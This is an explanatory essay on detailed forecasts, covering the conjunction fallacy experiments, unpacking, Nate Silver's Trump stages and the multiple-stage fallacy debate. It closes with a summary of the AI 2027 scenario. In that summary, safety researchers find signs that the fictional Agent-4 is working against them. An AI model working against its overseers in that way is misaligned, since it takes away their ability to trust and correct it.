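# Detailed AI scenarios, the conjunction objection, and the multiple-stage fallacy

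## How adding detail changes a forecast's probability

A scenario describes one possible future as a sequence of dated events. Critics of detailed AI scenarios, such as AI 2027, the month-by-month story that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, object that each added detail makes a story more persuasive and less probable. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has made this argument with a calculation. Defenders reply that splitting a forecast into many steps and multiplying modest probabilities can make almost any event look unlikely, an error known as the multiple-stage fallacy. Both arguments rest on a few rules of probability and on a line of experiments that began in the 1970s. To judge either one, a reader has to know whether a given probability is for the exact story, its main outcome, or that outcome by a given date.

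### Joint and conditional probability

The joint probability of several events is the probability that they all happen. The conditional probability of an event is its probability on the assumption that certain other events have happened. The chain rule connects them:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

The probability of a forecast is the product of the probabilities of its events, each given that the earlier ones have happened. Since no probability exceeds 1, adding an event lowers the product, or leaves it unchanged if that event is certain given the earlier ones.

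Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that a government will fall next year at 20%, then writes a story about how it falls. In the story the finance minister resigns, which she thinks is 50% likely if the government falls, and there is a general strike, which she thinks is 50% likely if the government falls and the minister resigns. The story has a probability of 10% with the resignation and 5% once the strike is added, but the chance that the government falls is still 20%.

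Suppose the government falls in twenty of a hundred equally likely versions of next year. In ten of those twenty the minister also resigns, and in five of those ten there is a strike too. A critic who gives the whole story a 5% chance is right, but the chance that the government falls is 20%, because it includes the fifteen versions in which the government falls some other way. Some of those fifteen follow alternative routes, which reach the same outcome without one or more of the steps in the story.

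Overall, the minister has a 25% chance of resigning. He resigns in 25 of the hundred years, and the government falls in ten of those, so the chance that it falls given a resignation is 10 in 25, or 40%. Learning that he had resigned would therefore raise the chance that the government falls from 20% to 40%, whereas adding his resignation to the forecast lowers the forecast's probability from 20% to 10%. People easily confuse the chance that the government falls given a resignation with the chance that both happen.

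Multiplying probabilities can also give too low an answer, if the events tend to occur together and the forecaster uses overall probabilities instead of conditional ones. In the same example, multiplying 20% by the minister's overall 25%, as if the two events were independent, gives 5% for the pair instead of the correct 10%. The shortfall grows with the number of steps.

### Modal year, median year and percentile

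A date is a detail like any other. A full forecast of when something will happen spreads probability over years, and several different dates can be called its "most likely" one. Here is an invented forecast for a new technology that cannot arrive before 2030.

| Year | Chance that it arrives in that year | Chance that it has arrived by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 15% | 15% |
| 2031 | 14% | 29% |
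| 2032 | 11% | 40% |
| 2033 | 9% | 49% |
| 2034 | 7% | 56% |

The remaining 44% covers every later year and the possibility that the technology never arrives.

The modal year, the one judged most likely, is 2030, though the forecaster thinks it 85% likely that the technology will not arrive that year. The median, or 50th percentile, is 2034, the year by which the technology is 50% likely to have arrived. The 25th percentile is 2031, because the total probability passes 25% by the end of that year. The mode is four years before the median because the forecast has a long tail of late dates. So an author can consistently set a story in 2030 while holding a median of 2034 and thinking the technology probably won't arrive in 2030.

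### Linda and the invasion of Poland

Under the conjunction rule, which follows from the chain rule, "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone, because every case of both is a case of A. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) showed how readily people commit the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging "A and B" more probable than A.

Tversky and Kahneman's best-known problem describes an invented woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She has a degree in philosophy, and as a student she worried about social justice and joined anti-nuclear protests. They asked 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second.

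Tversky and Kahneman then ran a series of experiments to try to eliminate the effect. Students might have taken "bank teller" to mean "bank teller and not a feminist", so another group of 119 rated each statement on a nine-point scale, which does not invite that reading. Still, 82% rated the conjunction higher. The error rate was 57% when the plain statement became "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", 56% when the question was which statement to bet $10 on, and 36% among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses.

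Tversky and Kahneman argued that people judge probability by representativeness, meaning how well the case fits the type. Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller. When they left out the character sketch and described her only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everybody followed the conjunction rule.

A second set of experiments is more relevant to scenarios. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants in a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts from industry, universities or research institutes, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations that year. Both groups marked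 their estimates on a scale from "less than .01%" to "50% or more". The geometric mean was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The second estimate was more than three times as high, although two events together cannot be more probable than one of them alone.

Other pairs of statements showed the same pattern with smaller gaps. Students put the chance of a North American flood that would drown more than 1,000 people at 2.2%, and the chance of a Californian earthquake that would cause such a flood at 3.1%. The Istanbul forecasters put the chance of a 30% fall in American oil consumption at 0.22%, and the chance of the same fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices at 0.36%. Tversky and Kahneman guessed that the oil effect was smaller because a fall in consumption already brings a price rise to mind, so the longer version added little that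 the forecasters had not thought of.

Adding a cause can make its effect look more likely. Representativeness does not obviously explain this, since an invasion of Poland is not "typical" of 1983. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people find it more natural to judge how likely the effect is given the cause than how likely both are together. In the example above, people would start from the 40% when the question calls for the 10%. To test the role of the causal link, Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about a Mr F., drawn at random from a health survey. The students judged whether it was more probable that he had had a heart attack, or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55, and 58% wrongly chose the second. In another version, the person over 55 was an unrelated Mr G. This kept the separate probabilities the same but removed the causal link, and the error rate fell to 29%.

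Tversky and Kahneman concluded that people anchor on the conditional probability, which raises their estimate of the joint probability, rather than simply substituting one for the other. When asked for percentages, the students who committed the fallacy estimated on average that 45% of men were over 55 and had had a heart attack. A new group, asked what percentage of men over 55 had had a heart attack, answered 59%.

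They thought scenarios could stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and set bounds on its probability. But they argued that scenarios can mislead badly as the main tool for estimating probabilities, for two reasons. Causally linked details can make a long story seem more probable than a part of it. Scenarios also favour an outcome that comes about through one sequence of likely steps over an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways, such as the failure of a careful plan. The second problem also affects some sceptics, since anyone who examines a single path will tend to overlook the others.

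Tversky and Kahneman also allowed that detail can make a forecast more useful even though it lowers the forecast's probability. A forecast of inflation between 6% and 9%, for example, may well be more useful than a forecast of 3% to 12%. They did not think usefulness explained their results, because people made the same error in numerical estimates and in bets, where usefulness should not matter.

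### What people hear in "probable"

The most persistent objection is that the subjects were not making a mistake about probability. *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited* (Hertwig and Gigerenzer, 1999) points out that "probable" in ordinary speech can mean plausible, conceivable or well supported by the evidence, and that sensible listeners choose the meaning that best fits the conversation. An experimenter who describes Linda at length presumably wants the description used. The description is irrelevant on the mathematical reading, since a feminist bank teller is a bank teller whatever Linda is like, so listeners settle on another reading.

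To find out what people think "probability" means, Hertwig and Gigerenzer had 18 Munich students rank the Linda statements and then explain the word for an imaginary participant who was not a native German speaker. Fifteen of the 18 violated the conjunction rule. Only 7 of the students' 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and the most common paraphrase was "possibility". In another study, the researchers asked how well Linda fitted each category before asking about probability, so that participants had already used the description. Violations fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students who thought aloud as they worked.

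Changing the wording to frequencies had a larger effect. When students read about 200 women like Linda and estimated how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers, none of 20 broke the rule in one study and 3 of 23 did in the next. Tversky and Kahneman had found a similar effect in their 1983 heart-attack survey, where the error rate was 65% when they asked for a percentage of the men and 25% when they asked how many of 100 men. They thought that counting individuals lets people see that one group is part of the other, whereas Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought the cause was that "how many" has only one meaning. In support, Hertwig and Gigerenzer reported that 67% of students broke the rule when the problem kept the 200 women but asked for a "probability". By their own account, though, part of the frequency effect has nothing to do with meaning, because people obey the rule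 more often when they estimate numbers than when they rank statements.

*Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001) recounts Kahneman and Tversky's 1996 reply that a person who sees both statements side by side has a clue that one contains the other, and that frequency wording makes the clue especially plain. When separate groups saw one statement each, the group that judged "bank tellers and active feminists" gave a higher average number than the group that judged "bank tellers", whether or not the question used frequencies. Hertwig answered that "and" is ambiguous too, since "We invited friends and colleagues" refers to everyone in either group. In his own experiment, separate groups of students estimated how many of 1,000 women like Linda fitted a given phrase. The average was 132 for bank tellers, 337 for "bank tellers and active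 feminists", and 125 for "bank tellers who are active feminists".

Kahneman and Hertwig designed the next experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. Each participant judged one target phrase about "100 people like Linda". The experiments differed in the filler items, the unrelated categories that participants judged along with the target. The table gives the average estimates.

| Phrase | Experiment 1: one filler item | Experiment 2: no filler items | Experiment 3: five filler items, ranked first |
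|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 24.6 | 21.4 | 14.3 |
| Joined by "and" | 39.9 | 30.4 | 26.4 |
| Joined by "and are" | 40.2 | 21.8 | 22.8 |

Hertwig had proposed the phrase "and are" as one that nobody would take to mean members of either group. It removed the conjunction effect only in the experiment without filler items. Kahneman's interpretation was that people reason analytically when they judge an item in isolation, but go back to judging by resemblance when they compare it with other categories. A parallel story about a bohemian named James produced no effect in the first experiment. At the end of the project, the collaborators still disagreed about what the results meant.

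Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021) repeated the test in a preregistered study of 1,032 people, *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*. They used no fillers, the set-up that had favoured Hertwig. For Linda, the average estimates were 9.9 for bank tellers, 18.8 for the conjunction worded with "and", and 19.6 for the one worded with "and are", so the clearer phrase did not reduce the effect. For James there was again no effect.

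The ambiguity of "and" therefore looks like a weak explanation, but the ambiguity of "probable" probably accounts for a good part of the highest error rates. The ambiguity of "probable" is harder to apply to the Istanbul result, because the professional forecasters there marked their answers on a percentage scale. Like someone reading a published scenario, those forecasters saw only one version and had no other to compare it with. The James story does show that an extra detail does not always persuade. Tversky and Kahneman warned that they had designed their problems to produce the error and that their figures did not indicate how common it is elsewhere.

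### Unpacking

A different kind of detail raises estimates without changing the event at all. "Death in an accident" and "death in a traffic accident, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident" describe exactly the same thing, but people tend to give the longer description a higher probability. This is the unpacking effect, and Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, built a theory of judgment around it. In their account people attach probabilities to descriptions of events. Each description has a certain amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it, and the judged probability of a hypothesis H against its alternative A is

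judged P(H) = s(H) / (s(H) + s(A))

where s stands for support. Say H has support 2 and A has support 8, so that the judged probability is 20%. If someone now lists the ways in which H could happen, and the list brings its support up to 3, the judgment rises to 3/11, about 27%. If someone lists the ways in which A could happen, and its support climbs from 8 to 12, the judgment of H falls to 2/14, about 14%. No new facts have come in, only reminders.

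To check whether people treat the list as a hint from the experimenter, Tversky and Koehler let chance choose the category. Each participant took the last digit of his or her telephone number and estimated the percentage of couples with that many children. The average estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. Tversky and Koehler also found that the effect was stronger for probabilities than for frequencies, which matches the Linda experiments. Their theory implies that when there are only two possibilities, the judged probabilities add up to exactly 100%. But in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found cases in which they add up to more and cases in which they add up to less.

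Unpacking suggests another way to read the Istanbul result. Perhaps the forecasters who saw only "suspension of diplomatic relations" could not think of a good reason for one, and the mention of Poland supplied it. Under the conjunction rule, the two averages cannot both be right, but the rule does not determine whether 0.47% was too high for the story or 0.14% was too low for the bare outcome. Tversky and Kahneman's own summary was that people overestimate outcomes that fit a familiar pattern, underestimate those that do not, or do both. If 0.14% was too low, the story was useful to its readers, provided that they used it to raise their estimate of the outcome and not their estimate of the story.

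The same mechanism can also lower a judged probability. A list of conditions that must all hold for something to happen is also a list of ways it could fail to happen, so by the formula above, the list should make the event seem less likely even before anyone multiplies the conditions' probabilities. The size of this effect on forecasts about technology is an open question, because these experiments concerned things like causes of death and family sizes.

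### "Burdensome Details"

In 2007, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who later named the multiple-stage fallacy, applied these results to futurists. His essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes the Istanbul experiment and notes that, because the groups were separate, the forecasters asked about a "suspension" could not have taken it to mean "suspension without an invasion". They had not read about an invasion. He then asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds to a prediction. His companion essay, *Burdensome Details* (2007), considers what the forecasters could have done better, given that none of them could see the comparison.

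Part of his answer is that a forecaster who sees two claims joined by "and" should lower the probability substantially, by "a factor of four, at least, according to the experimental details". In the 1983 results, the mean for the story was about 3.4 times the mean for the bare outcome, so that group needed a cut of at least that size to be consistent. "At least four" is therefore a fair estimate for them, but it is crude as a general rule. Adding a detail should multiply the probability by the detail's conditional probability given the rest of the story, which may be close to 1 for something the rest nearly guarantees and one in a thousand for an exact date or a named person.

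Yudkowsky also suggests counting improbability in bits, where each bit halves the chance. If a president is one bit unlikely to cut a certain programme and four bits unlikely to fund another, he is five bits unlikely to do both, a chance of 1 in 32. People tend to average the two instead, so that a believable claim seems to make up for an unbelievable one. Adding the bits is correct only if the second number is conditional on the first event, as the chain rule requires. Yudkowsky does not state this condition in the essay.

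He also suggests that the forecasters might have done better to think of reasons why the superpowers would break off relations, since the short statement covers a break "for any reason". Unpacking the statement in this way would have raised the first group's estimate.

In the last part of the essay, Yudkowsky warns that evidence for one detail of a story may not support the rest. Someone might present a package of strange ideas, including that universes replicate, and then argue only that universes replicate. That argument doesn't support the further claim that advanced civilisations manufacture the black holes that do the replicating. Yudkowsky recommends taking each detail separately and asking how anyone could know it. In his example, China rejects an international agreement on nanotechnology, an arms race follows, and humanity descends into war. "How do you know it will be China?" he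 asks. If nobody knows, the story that names China becomes less probable, but the chance that some country rejects such an agreement doesn't change.

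## Nate Silver's six stages for Trump and the naming of the multiple-stage fallacy

In essays from 2007, Yudkowsky warned futurists that each extra detail lowers a forecast's probability. In 2016 he described an opposite mistake, dividing an event into so many required steps that it looks nearly impossible. His main example was Nate Silver's forecast of Trump's chances of winning the Republican presidential nomination.

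### Six stages at 50%

In August 2015 Nate Silver, the statistician who founded the election-forecasting site FiveThirtyEight, published "Donald Trump's Six Stages of Doom". Trump was leading the Republican polls, but Silver put his chance of winning the nomination at 2%. According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference article on the case, Silver argued that Trump had to get through six stages and had at best a 50% chance of passing each one. The last column of the table follows from those 50% figures.

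| Stage | Chance of passing it, at best | Chance of the nomination after passing it |
|---|---|---|
| Free-for-all | 50% | 3% |
| Heightened scrutiny | 50% | 6% |
| Iowa and New Hampshire | 50% | 12.5% |
| Winnowing | 50% | 25% |
| Delegate accumulation | 50% | 50% |
| Endgame | 50% | 100% |

Multiplying six probabilities of 50% gives 1 in 64, or 1.6%, which rounds to Silver's 2%. This is the probability that Trump passes all six stages. It equals his probability of winning the nomination only if he must pass every stage to win.

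By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages, and Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the remaining two. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, a Facebook post from that month, Yudkowsky compared this with prediction markets, where betting prices implied a 74% chance that Trump would win the nomination.

Silver had already moved away from his own stages by then. In November 2015 he still put Trump's chances at "(considerably) less than 20 percent", according to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER: 'We basically got the Republican race wrong'*. In early January 2016, before any state had voted, his figure was 12 or 13% (Morris 2016, *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*). Trump had passed at most two stages at that point, which on the original figures gave him about a 6% chance. After watching Trump survive, Silver had raised his estimate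 to about twice that.

### Silver's account of his error

In May 2016, after Trump had effectively won the nomination, Silver published a long explanation of what had gone wrong. "We didn't just get unlucky," he wrote, as quoted in Business Insider's *NATE SILVER: Why I 'screwed up' on Donald Trump*. He thought his biggest mistake was probably that his early forecasts were educated guesses and did not come from a statistical model. Morris adds that expressing them as percentages made them look more precise than they were. Silver had not built a model because the current nomination process dates only from 1972, which left him too little data.

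Silver still believed that history had made Trump an underdog, but he thought there were too few past cases to justify a figure as low as 2%. Before the 2012 election he had criticised experts for dismissing the Republican candidate Herman Cain, who dropped out a month later. Silver thought he had overcorrected after that, which contributed to his overconfidence about Trump in 2015.

Silver later suggested that 10–12% would have been a better starting estimate. A reader of the Princeton poll analyst Sam Wang explained where this range came from. Silver had counted six to eight earlier candidates he thought comparable with Trump, all of whom had lost. If a forecaster starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and then sees n failures and no successes, the next candidate's chance of success is 1/(n + 2), which is 12.5% after six failures and 10% after eight.

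Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, criticized the correction. He wrote that choosing a starting estimate takes judgment and that a number chosen after the event only looks rigorous. He doubted that Silver would have revised the 2% if Trump had lost. Wang relied on polls, and in *Did data journalism lose* he judged that Trump's nomination had been nearly inevitable by early February, when Silver's stages implied a chance of at most 12.5%.

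Business Insider listed five lessons that Silver drew, and none of them concerned multiplying the stages. But six stages at 70% each give 12%, so the difference between Silver's first forecast and the one he later wished he had made is the difference between 50% and 70% at each stage. In August 2015 it would have been hard to say which of those was right for any single stage.

### Yudkowsky's three faults

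Yudkowsky had called the error the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy" because people often commit it while warning others against the conjunction fallacy. He renamed it the multiple-stage fallacy after a reader objected. He finds three faults in the usual case.

The most important fault, in Yudkowsky's view, is that people multiply probabilities that are not conditional on the earlier stages. To judge how likely Trump was to collect enough delegates between March and June, Silver needed to imagine a world in which Trump had already survived scrutiny, the first contests and the departure of weaker rivals. In that world, much of what Silver believed in August 2015 about Republican voters and party leaders would have turned out to be wrong. Yudkowsky suspects Silver instead imagined Trump collecting delegates in the world as Silver understood it in August.

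Yudkowsky thinks people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprise than when they experience one, so even a forecaster who tries to condition on the earlier stages will adjust too little. Silver's January estimate of 12 or 13% fits this idea.

The comparison between 25% and 74% is weaker evidence than it looks, however. The bettors in March knew that Trump had passed four stages, by what margins he had won, and who was left to oppose him. A forecaster in August had to average over every way Trump might get that far, including some in which he barely survived. The market price also gives no information about the first four stages. If Trump had a 50% chance of passing each of those, and a 74% chance of passing the last two together, as the market implied, the August forecast should have been 4.6%. That is about three times Silver's figure, but it would still have made Trump a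 long shot. Yudkowsky and the reference article both accept that a low initial probability might have been reasonable, but they object to the 25%.

A second fault is overlooking other routes to the outcome. If a candidate can skip a stage and still win, the product of all the stages is too low even when every factor is right. Yudkowsky did not think this had mattered much in Silver's forecast. The reference article, written later, argues that it did, because Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that there was no convention fight and the "Endgame" never took place.

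How much this matters depends on whether Trump had to pass both of the last two stages or could win the nomination through either one. Suppose that he could win either by collecting a majority of delegates in the primaries or, if he fell short, by winning at a divided convention. If each had a 50% chance, his chance after passing the first four stages would be 50% plus half of the remaining 50%, or 75%. Requiring him to pass both gives 25%. The close match with the market price is a coincidence, and Silver may have thought Trump very unlikely to win a divided convention.

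The third fault comes from people's reluctance to use probabilities near 0 or 100%. Suppose an event needs six steps, and each has an 85% chance given that the earlier ones have happened. The event then has a 38% chance. A cautious forecaster who lowers each estimate to 70% gets 12%, less than a third of the right answer, although each estimate is off by only 15 points. With twelve steps, the result would be about a tenth of the right answer.

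Splitting the stages more finely makes this worse. If the forecaster splits one 85% step into two equally likely ones, each must have a 92% chance for the total to stay the same. If she gives both 85% because that still feels natural for something fairly likely, their combined probability is 72%. Yudkowsky concludes that anyone can push the apparent probability of almost any event towards zero by listing enough stages, even when readers supply the numbers themselves. He adds that a sceptic who wants a low answer will be tempted to list more stages.

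He thinks people who have read about overconfidence are especially prone to this. In March the market's 74% implied something like a 90% chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and an 80% chance that he would then win the convention. (The reference article swaps these two numbers, and either order fits because the market price supports only their product.) Without a market price as evidence, anyone who proposed 90% and 80% for Trump would have sounded reckless. But choosing a modest-sounding probability at each step leads to the extreme conclusion that the event almost certainly won't happen.

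### Jeff Kaufman's reply

Yudkowsky's second and final example, which he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious", was a blog post by the programmer Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, the practice of freezing people at death in the hope that future technology will revive them. Kaufman had listed about thirty things that could go wrong and estimated the chance of each. He replied the next day in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), agreeing that people can mislead themselves with this method but denying that he had done so.

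Kaufman's probabilities were already conditional. He explained in a footnote to the original post that each one assumed none of the earlier failures had happened. For instance, his probability that his cryonics organisation would go out of business assumed that society had not collapsed. He conceded that it is very hard to fully account for an imagined surprise, and called this a real reason to take such predictions less seriously, but he had tried to do it. He thought it unlikely that running a simulated person would cost too much, because a world that had got as far as simulating people would probably have very cheap computers.

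His main path was to scan the frozen brain and run it as a simulation, and he thought the alternatives were too unlikely to count. He put the chance that doctors would revive the body below 0.1%, because the chemicals that protect tissue during freezing are so toxic. Other proposals, such as copies of the person in other universes, seemed even less likely to him.

On the drift towards the middle, Kaufman admitted that his first version had too many categories for "other" problems, which together gave a 75% chance of failure. In a later version he removed most of that probability, along with steps that he thought very likely to succeed. Yudkowsky still regarded the revised model as a trick based on unpacking. Kaufman also rejected the suggestion that he was a motivated sceptic. He had wanted cryonics to work, had set his probability threshold for signing up before he built the model, and would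 have signed up if the estimate had passed it.

Kaufman then defended the method in general, arguing that someone who makes a single guess about a large, uncertain matter has little to go on. Working through the steps forces the forecaster to think about each one and guards against the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect projects to go more smoothly than they do. He pointed out that two examples cannot show whether the method usually helps or hurts, and offered a third from business. Companies estimate how many people who see an advertisement will buy something by estimating the share who continue at each step of a "conversion funnel". Kaufman reported that the results are imperfect but "do pretty well", and much better than a guess at the overall rate.

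Conversion funnels are a good counterexample to the claim that multiplying stages always fails, but they are a poor guide to Trump or cryonics, for a reason Kaufman does not discuss. A company can observe thousands of customers at each step. The share of visitors who buy after clicking is also automatically conditional, because the company calculates it only from visitors who clicked. Silver and Kaufman had to imagine people, parties and technologies in circumstances nobody had observed.

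A commenter on a repost of Yudkowsky's essay used Kaufman's own numbers to show how difficult this is. The numbers implied only about a 3% chance that Kaufman would be frozen and stay frozen without a mishap. If that happened, there would probably be a reason, perhaps that cryonics had become large and successful. Scientists would then also be more likely to develop the technology for revival, so most of the later chances of failure would fall. The commenter did not think Kaufman's result was badly wrong, but doubted that anyone could make this adjustment properly for thirty events in turn.

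### Stages or inputs

Other commenters objected that the name could mean either that analysing an event in stages is itself a fallacy, or only that people make certain mistakes when they do so. They also complained that Yudkowsky had used the label against Kaufman without showing where Kaufman had gone wrong. Critics on LessWrong, the discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, later joked about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the chain rule is false. The chain rule is a theorem, so if a multiple-stage estimate is too low, either at least one of the conditional probabilities is too low or the list contains a step that the outcome doesn't require. A critic should be able to say which, and the name of the fallacy makes it easy to reject an estimate without doing so.

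Yudkowsky's text is consistent with both readings. A careful forecaster could in principle correct all three faults he describes. But he writes that he has never reasoned this way and advises others not to, and the reference article quotes him calling it "a doomed methodology". The disagreement is about whether people can correct the inputs in practice.

In *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), AronT defends the pessimistic answer with a stated confidence of 75%. AronT thinks that people pay too much attention to alternative routes, and that the main problem is a hidden connection between the estimates. A forecaster's habits of thought influence every estimate, so if the early ones turn out wrong, the later ones are probably wrong in the same direction. The forecaster can't easily allow for this, because someone can learn that a way of thinking has failed without knowing a better one.

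AronT compares this to a trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft on Monday, Walmart on Tuesday and Pfizer on Wednesday. By Thursday the trader should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing, even if the reasons for each bet were unrelated. The three losses suggest that the market is a better judge than the trader, even though they aren't evidence about Boeing itself. A forecaster who imagines four surprises in a row should likewise give more weight to whoever would have predicted them.

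Faulty inputs can also push an answer upward. Suppose an event could happen in six independent ways, each with a 15% chance. The event then has a 62% chance. A forecaster whose estimates drift towards the middle might give each way a 30% chance and arrive at 88%. The same habit makes an event look less likely when the forecaster lists its requirements instead.

### Experiments on breaking a problem into parts

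Psychologists call the general technique decomposition, and they have tested it mainly on quantities. Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) published the first direct test in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*. They asked 151 students at the Wharton business school to estimate up to five quantities, such as how many pounds of tobacco the United States had produced in 1969. Half the students gave a single answer. The others estimated the parts, such as the population, the share who smoked and the number of cigarettes a day, and the researchers did the arithmetic. They measured error as a ratio, so an estimate of half or twice the true value was wrong by a factor of 2.

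In 13 comparisons across three groups of students, decomposition did significantly better in nine and worse in one. It helped most on the questions that students knew least about. For tobacco, 64% of the single answers were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the decomposed ones. In a side experiment, 11 students who had to devise their own breakdown did worse than 11 who received a ready-made one, though the difference was not statistically significant.

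Nineteen years later, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, found a narrower benefit. They suspected that decomposition helps mainly when the answer is a very large number that people are very unsure about. They recruited 280 people through a university newspaper, randomly assigned them to answer directly or in parts, and collected 1,078 estimates of ten quantities. The table shows the average factor by which the estimates were wrong.

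| Quantity | True value | Error of single estimates | Error of decomposed estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US, square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
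| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown worldwide per year | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Decomposition improved five of the six estimates of very large numbers, in some cases enormously, but worsened three of the other four. Estimates of Argentine immigration got worse because participants built them up from the US population, which they misjudged by a factor of about two, and were no surer about the other parts than about the total. Their errors also reinforced one another. In MacGregor and Armstrong's example of this effect, multiplying two parts that are each 20% too high makes the total 44% too high. MacGregor's later survey, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, recommends the technique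 only when people can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole.

This advice supports some of Yudkowsky's argument. If a forecaster shades the probability of every likely step towards the middle, all the errors point the same way, which is when multiplication does most harm. The advice also counts against using the method for Trump, since the "winnowing" stage was hardly easier to guess than the nomination. But the experiments don't show that decomposed answers tend to be too low. The error ratio treats overestimates and underestimates alike, and in the worst failure, Argentine immigration, at least three-quarters of the decomposed estimates were too high.

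They also concern quantities rather than the probabilities of events. An estimate of a quantity can be too high or too low by any factor, whereas a step with a true probability of 85% can be underestimated by much more than it can be overestimated. Researchers have also studied decomposed probability forecasts, for example in *The consistency, coherence and calibration of holistic, decomposed and recomposed judgemental probability forecasts* (Wright, Saunders and Ayton, 1988) and *Decomposition in the assessment of judgemental probability forecasts* (Bunn and Salo, 1995). The people who warn of the multiple-stage fallacy have not based their case on this research.

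There is very little evidence that the method is systematically biased downward. Yudkowsky offered two examples, and only Silver's forecast has a known outcome. One event can't establish that a 2% forecast was wrong, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Silver's article also drew attention because Trump won. More than a dozen other Republicans sought the nomination that year and lost, and six stages at 50% each would have been a good forecast for almost any of them. AronT, who believes in the bias, had seen several claims that the method produces low probabilities in practice but no good evidence for them.

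A low answer doesn't by itself show bias. If the conjunction fallacy has made a forecaster's overall impression too high, multiplying the steps' probabilities should give a lower number.

The only evidence from a forecasting tournament in this debate is one participant's recollection. In the discussion of Kaufman's reply, a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a research programme that scored thousands of volunteers on their predictions of world events, recalled that the top forecasters had multiplied stages "all the time" and that nobody had thought the results inaccurate. This is some evidence for the method, since those forecasters had a measured record of good predictions, but it does not include a comparison of their scores with and without the method.

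## Gary Marcus's calculation against AI 2027

Nate Silver multiplied the probabilities of six stages to forecast a race that was decided within nine months. In 2025, Gary Marcus applied the same kind of multiplication to AI 2027, a scenario that runs to 2035, and got a much smaller number. Whether his number is fair depends on what happens in the scenario.

### The story and its appendices

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* appeared on its own website in April 2025. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. His co-authors were Eli Lifland, a leading competitive forecaster; Thomas Larsen, a former AI safety researcher; Romeo Dean, a Harvard computer science student; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the material to make it more readable. They worked forward one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They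 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

The story begins in mid-2025, covers a few months at a time until the end of 2026, then goes month by month through 2027. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI systems to speed up its own AI research, so each system helps build the next. In the table, a speed-up of 3 means OpenBrain's researchers improve their algorithms as much in one week as they would in three without AI.

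| System | Date in the story | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | Late 2025 | Good at many things and "great" at helping with AI research; speed-up of 1.5 by early 2026 |
| Agent-2 | January 2027 | Almost as good as top human experts at designing and running experiments; speed-up of 3 |
| Agent-3 | March 2027 | A superhuman coder, which does the coding work of an AI company's best engineer faster and more cheaply; speed-up of 4, then 10 by June |
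| Agent-4 | September 2027 | Better at AI research than any human; speed-up of about 50 |
| Agent-5 | November 2027 | Far better at AI research than the best human, and by mid-2028 far beyond top experts in every field |

In February 2027 Chinese spies use an insider's credentials to steal Agent-2's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, in under two hours. The theft helps keep DeepCent, the invented Chinese rival, only months behind OpenBrain, which gives OpenBrain's leaders a reason not to slow down. In September the company's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. A whistleblower gives their memo to the *New York Times*, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

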